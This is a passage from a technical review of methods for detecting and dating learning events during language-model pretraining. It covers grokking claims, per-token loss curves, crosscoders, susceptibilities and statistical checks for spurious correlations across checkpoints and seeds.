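Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that grokking occurs in pretraining. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its components, called experts. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They found no delay between memorization and generalization common to all the data. But when they paired groups of training texts with similar groups of questions, accuracy rose sharply after the loss had levelled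 off, which they call local grokking.

I don't find this convincing, because the grouping builds in much of the pattern. They sorted the questions by the step from which the model always answered them correctly, so accuracy within each group has to jump at that step. They sorted the training texts by the step at which the loss settled. Any pairing of texts and questions in which the loss settles before the accuracy jumps will look like grokking. "Memorized" is also a doubtful label because, as they acknowledge, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it.

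They also report that related texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts after memorization, and that this similarity tracked benchmark accuracy. For mathematics, the rank correlation has an absolute value of 0.9487. Four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tie would give exactly this value, so the result may rest on very few points.

Muckatira and colleagues also object that the study's fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains, and that its definition of grokking relies on training loss without a held-out set. They offer their own lag between exposed and unexposed phrases as a closer analogue to grokking. Their comparison is better, but the full BLiMP sentences don't occur in the training text, so it compares more familiar material with less familiar material rather than memorized material with new material.

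The case for grokking would be stronger if researchers compared the loss on passages the model has trained on with the loss on similar passages it hasn't, and found a gap that opens early in training and closes late. To test whether a single pass through the data removes the delay in generalization, a researcher could train two copies of the same small model, one on fresh text and the other on many repeats of a small sample. If the delay were equally long in both runs, this explanation would be wrong.

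### Gradual or partial learning

The model may also improve at something gradually, with no distinct event to date. Minniti and colleagues show an intermediate case with 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. On one task, the loss dropped to a plateau near half a bit when the network learned the first part and dropped again when it learned the second, giving two events to date. If a task had twenty parts learned at different times across training, the loss would fall steadily and any single date would be arbitrary.

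Coarse measurement can make sudden learning look gradual. For example, if ten runs each jump at a different step, their average rises smoothly. Showing that an ability is learned gradually requires testing a single run at closely spaced checkpoints, with inputs that require only that ability. A sudden change under those conditions would refute the claim that learning was gradual.

### No event, or an event that the measure missed

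Dilution, overlap, coarse checkpoint spacing, a failing sampler and a trend shared by every curve all hide events that did occur. Gradual learning produces no sharp event. Training on each text only once removes the grokking delay but not necessarily the ability, and a task that is too hard for the model may never produce an event. A mismatched diagnostic set can hide an event, because the model has the ability but doesn't show it on those inputs, or there may be no event because the model never learns to handle them.

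BLiMP has examples of both kinds. Muckatira and colleagues excluded 46 of its 67 sets of sentence pairs, 19 because accuracy already averaged at least 70% between steps 100 and 300, and 27 because accuracy never reached 80%. A geometric measure could stay flat on all 46. Earlier checkpoints might reveal a change in the first group, but more checkpoints from the same 2,000 steps would not help with the second, because the models had not learned the pattern by the end.

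Many published null results are harder to classify. *The Ignition Index* (2026) computes an index from how well probes can read information at successive layers. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes found one in Pythia-410M at step 256, where the index rose by 67% on average. It found none in Pythia-1.4B, and the paper suggests that the larger model's representations are more distributed.

That may be true, but the analysis used only 19 checkpoints and required at least three on each side of a change. Using a different measure, Song and colleagues found a large jump in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512. So the larger model probably did change abruptly, and the index may have missed it.

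To tell the two cases apart, a researcher should first test the model's behaviour across checkpoints, on inputs that call for the ability, to find when the ability appears. If behaviour never changes sharply, there was no sharp event for the geometric measure to detect. If it does, the researcher should test the same measure on an event known to occur in those checkpoints, such as the formation of induction heads. A measure that can't detect induction heads will probably also miss a rarer ability, so its flat curve isn't evidence that nothing happened.

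## Splitting the data, the model or its features to find hidden events

The mean loss can hide a change that affects few tokens, so several research groups have instead tracked single tokens, single features of the hidden states, or the response of one attention head to one kind of text. These methods have revealed changes that the mean loss doesn't show, but they produce so many curves that some will contain a jump by chance. Several also return a date or a group even when there was no event.

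### A learning curve for every token

The simplest split is to track the loss on each token separately instead of averaging across tokens. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) did this in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, changing the seed and the data order. They took ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences and recorded the loss on each token at 222 checkpoints per run. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's loss and computed several summary numbers from it. The "age of acquisition" is the point where the curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. "Forgettability" is the sum of all the rises along the curve.

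Many tokens had sudden drops or rises in loss, and these recurred across runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Age of acquisition correlated at 0.84 between runs, and forgettability at 0.79. More frequent tokens were learned earlier and forgotten less.

The agreement between runs is good evidence that most of these bends aren't random noise. It doesn't show that each one marks a new ability, because the runs shared the same training settings. The models trained on their 5.1 billion tokens more than six times, so overfitting may also explain some of the late rises on unseen text.

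The age of acquisition can be misleading too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand tokens, and the model eventually predicts it in a certain sentence with a loss of 5 bits. The halfway point is 10.3 bits, but a model that knows only how common the word is already has a loss of 10.0 bits. The age of acquisition would then mark when the model learned word frequencies, not when it learned to use the rest of the sentence.

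The fitted curve also blurs sudden changes, because it has 25 segments on a logarithmic time axis. If they are equally wide between steps 100 and 1,000,000, each covers a 45% increase in the step number, so a jump at step 10,000 becomes a slope thousands of steps long. Researchers can date a jump more precisely from the unsmoothed losses.

### Splitting each token's loss by direction

Even a single token's loss curve can mix several skills. In three-digit addition, one of these is carrying. To find it, Kangaslahti and colleagues further split each token's loss by direction in weight space, using a method they call Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

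When the weights move a short way, the loss on a token $x$ changes by roughly the slope of that loss times the distance moved. This change can be divided among a set of perpendicular directions $b$:

$$\ell_x(w_{t+1}) - \ell_x(w_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla \ell_x(w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

For example, suppose the weights move 0.01 along a direction in which the loss on a digit that needs a carry has a slope of −20. The movement lowers that loss by 0.2 nats, but it doesn't change the loss on a digit where the slope is zero.

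The method has four steps:

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals, compute the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, ignoring any directions already in the set. The addition experiment adds one every 200 steps, for a total of 50. Discard those along which the mean loss rises over the whole run.

2. For each token and direction, add up the loss changes from one checkpoint to the next, with a small correction for curvature. The running total is the token's "projected loss" in that direction.

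3. Within each direction, remove the tokens whose projected loss rises (47% of them on average, in the addition experiment). Cluster the remaining curves by shape, using an algorithm that leaves outliers out of any cluster.

4. Look for what the tokens in each cluster have in common.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on 5,000 answer digits, knowing whether each one received a carry. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the digits in any cluster received a carry. That is close to chance, since about half of all tens and hundreds digits do. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best cluster received a carry.

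The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because its 97% is the best result from 50 directions, each with its own clusters, while the ordinary loss gave only two clusters in all. Random directions reached 90%, so splitting by direction helps a lot, but the choice of directions matters less for finding carries than the 97% suggests.

The choice matters more for late changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it comes after step 1,000, when the mean loss is already flat. By this definition, 35.5% of POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for ordinary loss curves.

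The definition is too generous, though. It dates the breakthrough in a curve $f$ to the step $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+100)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-100)]$$

Every curve has a maximum, so even a curve without a breakthrough is given a date. For pure noise over 10,000 steps, the average date would be near step 5,000, which counts as hidden. For a falling loss, the formula as printed picks out where the drop levels off, not where it starts. The low rate for random directions suggests that noise doesn't explain most of the result, but requiring a minimum drop would make the count more convincing.

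They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, they kept 26, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after a parenthetical phrase. (Their stated interval of 750 steps would give only about 19 directions in a run of 14,000 steps, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.)

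This part is harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. The cluster descriptions were generated from part-of-speech tags and refined by hand, using the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre. Repeated line breaks form a cluster in at least three directions, which suggests that some clusters reflect tokens that are easy to tell apart on almost any measure. Labelling random groups of tokens in the same way would show how often a simple description turns up by chance.

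POLCA is poorly suited to most public checkpoints. Its approximation gets worse the further the weights move between checkpoints. The Wikipedia analysis used a checkpoint every 200 steps, while Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would need directions that take less compute to find and checkpoints that are further apart, with a weaker signal for the clustering.

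### How much do simple word statistics explain?

A model's predictions also change during training for reasons that have little to do with any particular ability. To measure this, Michaelov and colleagues asked how well three simple statistics predict the probability a model gives to a word. They fitted this regression at each of 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia, PolyPythias, the GPT-2 runs and Parc:

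$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx a + b_1\log p_{\text{word}} + b_2\log p_{\text{5-gram}} + b_3\,s$$

Here $p_{\text{word}}$ is the word's frequency, and $p_{\text{5-gram}}$ is its probability given the four preceding words, both estimated from counts in a training corpus. The term $s$ is the similarity between the word's meaning and that of its context, computed from published word vectors. The test sentences came from web text and did not occur in the models' training data.

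The three statistics explained at least half of the variance in the models' log-probabilities at every checkpoint after step 32 (slightly later in the two smallest Pythia models). At the peak, they explained 86 to 98%. The fit was almost the same on held-out words.

The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. The weight on word frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers, went through the same phases, and from step 80 onward the predictions of any two Parc models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Chang and colleagues saw a similar progression in their own runs. At step 100, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the tokens their models generated. The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies around step 1,000, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram probabilities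 in turn.

A subtler signal has to improve on this baseline. If a geometric measure changes while a model is shifting from word frequencies to longer sequences, that shift is the first explanation to consider. A researcher can subtract the regression's predictions from the model's and look for the ability in what remains, or use test items on which the statistics favour the wrong answer, such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun, "cabinet", would take "is".

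Any good predictor of English will often agree with 5-gram probabilities, so a high $R^2$ in the regression doesn't mean that the model computes them. A model's weight on 5-grams could rise because the model improved at grammar. The phases also depend on which statistics go into the regression, and adding a measure of grammar or topic might produce another phase.

The timing of the phases also varies between models. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models entered them before the larger one. The models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia to reach them, even though each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens.

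### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

The methods so far split the model's predictions, but researchers can also split its hidden states. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as "plural noun". Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next, because feature 12 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 12 in another.

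A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through each checkpoint $c$, combines the hidden states $x_c$ into one set of feature strengths $f$, and uses those to rebuild every $x_c$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}f + b^c$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty keeps most feature strengths at zero. Each feature has one output vector per checkpoint. If that vector is very short at an early checkpoint and long at a later one, the feature emerged between the two.

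Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features on 400 million tokens of text. They also wanted to know which features matter for a task, in this case making a verb agree with its subject. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop if the feature were set to zero. A feature's relative effect at checkpoint $c$ is then

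$$\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

In Pythia, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. Overall, importance shifted from features for particular word fragments to features for grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, several early features responded to only one language. Later, more of its important features were shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

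Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps early and hurts later looks the same as one that helps throughout. The formula also gives only shares of the total, so a feature with a small effect can have a value of 0.99. The estimate comes from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee a causal effect. The feature names are partly subjective.

The choice of checkpoints affects these results even more. Bayazit and colleagues chose four per model, at points where accuracy or the hidden states changed, and compared them two or three at a time. In Pythia, agreement accuracy rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so most of their checkpoints come from that period. The last two are at 4 and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 2,000 and 143,000, so a feature that appears only at the last one could have formed at any point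 in the 141,000 steps between them. Finding large changes between checkpoints is also unsurprising, because they chose the checkpoints to capture large changes.

A feature can also seem to disappear and return. One feature for "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints, the second at 4 billion tokens. The model may have stopped using the feature and then started again, or another feature in the dictionary may have covered the same words at the second checkpoint. A second crosscoder with more checkpoints between the first and third would help distinguish these explanations.

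### The output layer has its own timeline

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows features through many more checkpoints. Part of its method comes from a 2025 crosscoder study of Pythia by Ge and colleagues, which fitted features to hidden states from 800 million tokens of text. In that study, a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there is large enough. A feature can therefore switch on or off during training while keeping its number in the dictionary.

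He and colleagues apply this to weights instead of hidden states. They study the readout, the matrix that turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Each token $v$ has a row $w_v$ in this matrix, and its score is $h \cdot w_v$. If the hidden state has become $h'$ and the row $w_v'$ by a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w_v'-w_v)$$

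A better prediction can therefore come from a better hidden state, a better readout, or both. If we date an event using only the model's output, we can't tell which of these improved.

They fitted crosscoders to the readout rows at 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B. To find when the readout changed most, they combined six measures of change into one score. To see how often the measures' peaks would line up by chance, they shifted each measure in time by a different amount and recomputed the score. In Pythia, the score peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600, and the peak stood out from the shifted versions in all three models ($p$ = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04). In OLMo 2, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000 but did not stand out ($p$ = 0.12).

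Pythia has no checkpoint at step 1,600, so the end of that window is approximate. Learning-rate warmup also ends within the window, at step 1,430. When He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters, halving the warmup did not move the typical peak of the readout features. Raising only the readout's learning rate from a quarter of the normal rate to four times that rate moved the peak earlier, from step 128 to step 64 to step 32. With only one run per setting and 16 checkpoints, they could have missed a small effect of warmup.

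The choice of checkpoints changed how individual features appeared to develop far more than it changed the window. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, that share fell to 0.02%, so a researcher who left out the first few checkpoints would conclude that such features hardly exist.

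The delay in the readout matters for working out when a model gains an ability. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, so the gap isn't simply the result of fitting a flexible probe. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't mean the rest of the model was already using the information.

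He and colleagues also kept the hidden states fixed and swapped in the readout from another checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. So the readout lags behind the hidden states, but much less by step 512. Swaps over longer periods are harder to interpret. The final readout raised agreement accuracy on step-1,000 hidden states from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when they rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

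The lag overlaps with the interval in which induction appears in Pythia (steps 512 to 1,000). The lag can't fully explain that event, because Howe's induction score is measured from attention heads, not through the readout. It is a bigger concern for early abilities that researchers date only by the model's answers. A probe on the same examples would show whether the information was there earlier.

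### How each attention head responds to each token

Susceptibilities split the model and the data together. They use the same kind of sampler as the LLC. For an attention head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only that head's weights move, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token. If changes to the head that hurt the model overall are especially bad for this token, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it. Up to a scaling factor, the susceptibility approximates how fast the head's refined LLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context.

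In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured susceptibilities throughout training in the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 numbers, one susceptibility per head. They plotted each list as a point on a map using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar points close together.

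At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variance, so the heads responded almost in unison. It still accounted for 95.2% at the end, which left only a small part for the differences between heads, where induction shows up. The average susceptibility on repeated sequences began to change around step 2,000, and the change became rapid shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the tokens in these sequences also separated from the others on the map, in the same period as the LLC stage in which induction heads form.

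That agreement is useful, but the two measures are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues used the LLC stages to choose the four checkpoints for their maps, and both measures rely on the same type of sampler. They computed the averages at many more steps, so the averages are better evidence of timing than the maps.

The maps also revealed a group nobody had been looking for, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. It was separate by step 9,000, and by the end of training, a space's position in the group depended on how many spaces came before it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model develops a way to count spaces, though they haven't found the mechanism. Contexts with similar numbers of spaces are also similar inputs, so they might end up close together without any counting. The model's small vocabulary also makes single spaces unusually common. A direct test would be to ablate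 heads and check whether predictions still depend on the number of spaces.

UMAP can create misleading shapes because it distorts long distances and spreads points out evenly. The group of spaces stayed separate when Wang and colleagues changed UMAP's main setting, and the overall pattern was similar in four seeds. But they advise caution about the geometry and haven't shown that the maps work for larger models.

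In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters without relying on the map. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the fraction of a group's links that lead outside it. Some of the 510 clusters they found separate different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics. Others combine different words with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should".

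About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. This support is weakened by the fact that many clusters contain only one token, since a feature that responds to that token could match without capturing its role. In larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same clusters had conductances well below 1, while random groups were close to 1. A harder test would compare the clusters with groups that share a final token but differ in its role. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm's settings.

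All 510 clusters come from the trained model, so they don't show when anything formed. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a pattern to be near zero until the model learns it and then to grow. Pythia-14M would be a good model to test this on, since PolyPythias includes ten runs of that size.

### What each method needs from a checkpoint suite

| Study | What it separates | Checkpoints used | What the results describe |
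|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Single tokens in context | 222 in each of five runs | Training over time |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Tokens and directions in weight space | Every 20 steps for addition, every 200 for Wikipedia | Training over time |
| Michaelov and colleagues | The influence of three word statistics | 1,418 across all models | Training over time |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Features in the middle layer | Four per model, two or three at a time | A few points in training |
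| He and colleagues | Features of the readout | 32 for each main model | Training over time |
| Wang and colleagues (susceptibilities) | Attention heads and types of token | Four for the maps, more for the averages | Training over time |
| Gordon and colleagues | Groups of tokens with similar responses | One | A trained model |

For a study of public checkpoints, token-level loss is usually the best starting point, because it needs only forward passes and works on any suite. The word-statistics regression also needs counts from the training corpus. The readout crosscoder needs no text, but fitting a crosscoder to the hidden states of three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes roughly 12 hours on one A100 GPU. It makes sense to fit a hidden-state crosscoder only for the interval in which the token curves change, and to refit it with one or two different checkpoints before trusting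 the history of any single feature.

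## Testing a signal against trends, seeds and false alarms

A researcher who follows thousands of tokens, features or attention heads through training will find some whose curves bend just as an ability appears. Many of these matches are coincidences, because almost everything in a network changes during training, much of it at the same time. To rule out a coincidence, the researcher needs to apply statistical checks to the original run, then look for the signal in runs with other seeds, and then in runs where the ability cannot form. Showing that the signal matters for the ability also requires intervening during training.

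### Two curves that both rise

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value in a series with its rank and correlates the ranks. If two quantities both rise at every one of 154 checkpoints, both sets of ranks run from 1 to 154 and the correlation is exactly 1. The run's total electricity use also rises throughout training, so its correlation with either quantity would be 1 as well.

The p-value is no help, because the usual formula treats the 154 checkpoints as independent. Take two unrelated series with no trend at all, in which each value has a correlation of $\varphi$ with the one before. They carry about as much information as

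$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

independent points. With $\varphi = 0.95$, 154 checkpoints are worth about 8. A correlation between 8 independent points has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.16 for 154.

One remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the levels. Two steady rises become two constants, so the correlation disappears. But differencing assumes the two quantities change in the same interval. If a signal leads its event by five checkpoints, the changes may not correlate until the researcher shifts one series by five. Differencing also increases noise relative to the real change. If a quantity rises steadily by 1 over the whole run and each measurement has an error of 0.02, the real change per interval is 0.0065, while the error of a difference is 0.028.

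Partial correlation removes whatever a third quantity $z$, such as the training step or the learning rate, can explain:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If a signal and an ability correlate at 0.90 with each other and each correlates at 0.95 with the training step, their partial correlation controlling for the step is −0.03, so almost no correlation remains. Partial correlation assumes that the researcher has chosen the right controls and that each relationship is linear (in the ranks, for the rank version). *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, repeats its test with linear, quadratic and logarithmic time trends because a trend may not be linear. A researcher can also control for too much. If a change in geometry improves an ability by lowering the loss, controlling for the loss removes the effect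 the researcher wants to find.

Removing a trend can create a pattern. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) subtracted a five-point moving average from loss curves and found correlations of −0.298 and −0.348 between values one and two epochs apart. Noise put through the same filter gives −0.30 and −0.35. When a straight-line trend was removed instead, both correlations shrank to about −0.02, roughly what noise gives with that method. Running the whole analysis on random numbers beforehand takes a few minutes and catches this kind of error.

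Researchers often use a block bootstrap to put an interval around a correlation. They cut the run into blocks of neighbouring checkpoints, draw blocks at random with replacement until the series is as long as before, and recompute the correlation. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The blocks have to be longer than the span over which checkpoints depend on each other, but long blocks leave few to draw from. For example, 154 checkpoints contain fewer than ten blocks of 16. Researchers also have to remove the trend before resampling. Otherwise, two quantities that rise at every checkpoint will have a rank correlation of 1 in every resample, and the interval will contain only the value 1.

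Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, applied most of these tools to 144 components of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. They correlated each component's Fisher trace (how sensitive the predictions are to its weights) with the effect of ablating it. The median correlation was 0.59 for raw values, 0.15 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step, and 0.51 for changes between checkpoints with the same controls. When they instead paired each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation curve of all the components, they got 0.50, so most of the association in the changes is movement that the whole model shares. Differencing removes a steady drift but not rises and falls that affect every component at once. A deliberately mismatched pairing is an easy way to find them.

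With few checkpoints, even a strong correlation can be inconclusive. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposes a score for how strongly training responds to small perturbations. Over ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with the final response, compared with 0.984 for the learning rate alone. After controls for learning rate and update size, the score had a partial correlation of 0.692 with the growth of the perturbation, but with so few checkpoints the p-value was 0.057. Adding the score to a simple prediction reduced the error by 14.5%, with an interval from −3.3% to 30.7%.

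### Many looks at one run

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off on one in twenty series where nothing has happened. On 20 independent series, it goes off at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Testing 144 components at a 5% false-alarm rate should produce about seven false alarms. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides that rate by the number of series tested. With 20 series, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% even if the series are related, but it misses weaker real changes.

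Related series require a more sensitive test. After removing the trends, the researcher shifts all the series in time by the same random amount, keeps the date of the event fixed, and records the best match between any of the series and the event. Repeating this many times shows how good the best match tends to be by chance.

Each repeated check during training also adds a chance of a false alarm. If noise is independent across checkpoints, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint would go off in 79% of uneventful runs with 154 checkpoints. Dating an event by the first time a signal crosses a threshold has a similar problem. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) estimates when two training runs stop resembling each other by sliding a 20-epoch window along their accuracy curves, one epoch at a time. It removes a linear trend in each window, compares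 the correlation with 250 values from a null distribution, and takes the first window in which the runs look unrelated. The null distribution helps guard against error in a single window, but across many windows one noisy dip in the correlation can still set the date too early.

Unreported tests are the hardest to count. A researcher who tries every combination of four layers, three smoothing widths and five thresholds has tried 60 detectors, even if the paper describes only one. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing these choices in advance, or by using some training runs to make them and others to test the resulting detector.

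### What ten seeds show

Van der Wal and colleagues found that the ten PolyPythias runs of each size mostly develop alike. Average accuracy is similar across seeds, and linguistic information enters the hidden states at around the same time, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Individual answers vary more between seeds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between seeds peaks at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settles at about 0.5. The researchers suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models start with the same wrong default answer.

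Some of their evidence for consistency needs the trend checks above. They report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes for three measures of the hidden states. They computed these correlations on levels rather than changes, pooled over tasks and checkpoints, so a rise shared across model sizes during training would be enough to produce high values.

In the two outlier runs at 410M, seeds 3 and 4, accuracy dropped suddenly. To test whether the weights could be used to detect the problem earlier, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics such as the size and variance of the weights at each checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one state early and later returned to previous ones. The outliers began to deviate from the stable runs in these states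 long before they did in accuracy.

Among the ten 410M runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because the regression had four free predictors, and four random predictors would explain 44% on average. Two of the runs failed, so the regression mainly had to separate those two from the rest. The regression was also no use for forecasting, since reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

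### Abilities that some runs never acquire

Single abilities vary much more between seeds than average accuracy does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the PolyPythias models on a sequence of digits followed by most of the same sequence, checking whether the most likely next token completed the repetition. All ten runs solved this at 160M and at 410M. At smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the others succeeded at very different steps. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

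*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an account of the same work for general readers, describes a 410M run in which the probability of the correct digit stayed near zero for most of training and then abruptly rose to about 0.6. It also reports that runs of the same size reached similar training losses despite their different abilities.

By contrast, the induction heads in Howe's Pythia measurements all formed between the same two checkpoints. Completing this prompt probably takes more than a working induction head. The test also uses only one prompt, so a date may reflect the prompt as much as copying in general. Baherwani and colleagues searched for the date by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints. This takes about 8 tests instead of 154 but works only if a model keeps the ability once it has gained it, which they report was true for their tasks.

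The differences between seeds have been attributed to initialization, but the standard PolyPythias seeds also change the batches of text, so these runs can't separate the two effects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) warns that the suite's "weight-seed" checkpoints vary neither the initialization nor the order of the data, and describes training new models instead. One of the new models behaved unlike the others. It had been trained with a newer version of the code, whose different learning-rate schedule raised the total learning rate by about 6%. An apparent difference between seeds can therefore be an unintended difference in training settings.

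Variation between seeds can also change how accuracy appears to improve with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of each size on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalized well and one that did poorly. A plot of accuracy against model size for a single seed can therefore show a sudden leap or a fairly smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

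### What one run per configuration cannot show

A single run, like the public checkpoints that Howe measured, can show that a signal came before an event. It cannot show whether runs with earlier signals also have earlier events, or how often the signal appears without the event.

Random variation between runs also affects comparisons between model sizes. Wang and Du used only the seed-3 run at each of five Pythia sizes, so any trend across those sizes includes this variation. In PolyPythias, one state change came at about step 58,000 in the 70M runs and step 61,000 in the 160M runs, with spreads of 3,300 and 1,500 steps. If those spreads are standard deviations of roughly normal distributions, comparing one run of each size would show the opposite order about one time in five.

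More checkpoints don't solve this. With several runs, each run should count as one observation. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* computes a correlation within each run, then averages the correlations across runs and counts how many are positive. If 90 out of 90 are positive, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of runs with a positive correlation has a lower bound of 96%.

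### Models that switch back and forth

An ability may come and go even within a single run. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy on sums went from 81% to zero and back in one of several tests that Wen and colleagues built to distinguish following a surface pattern from solving the task. They call switching between the two "mode-hopping", and it also appears in Apertus, a second model family. In another test, the prompt contained about 90 innocuous facts about a historical figure. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo 3 32B named the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

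Sampling error can't explain swings this large. The arithmetic test has 494 questions, so an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of under 2 percentage points. The switching persists when Wen and colleagues score probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints only reduces it.

The model doesn't switch at the same time on every task. Across checkpoints, performance with reversed labels correlated at only 0.43 between two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. A single number for the whole model, such as RankMe, is therefore unlikely to track both.

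Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which one dominates. They tested this by continuing to train one OLMo 3 32B checkpoint on selected text. The model kept matching patterns when the text came from parts of the original run that had favoured pattern-matching, and kept generalizing when it came from parts that had favoured generalizing. Random text let it switch. This supports a role for the data, but the experiment was small and measured the results with the same test used to select the text.

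These reversals are useful for testing a geometric signal. Any curve that rises once can match an ability that appears once, but a measure that rose and fell with the ability through several reversals would be very hard to explain as a trend.

### Values read before they settle

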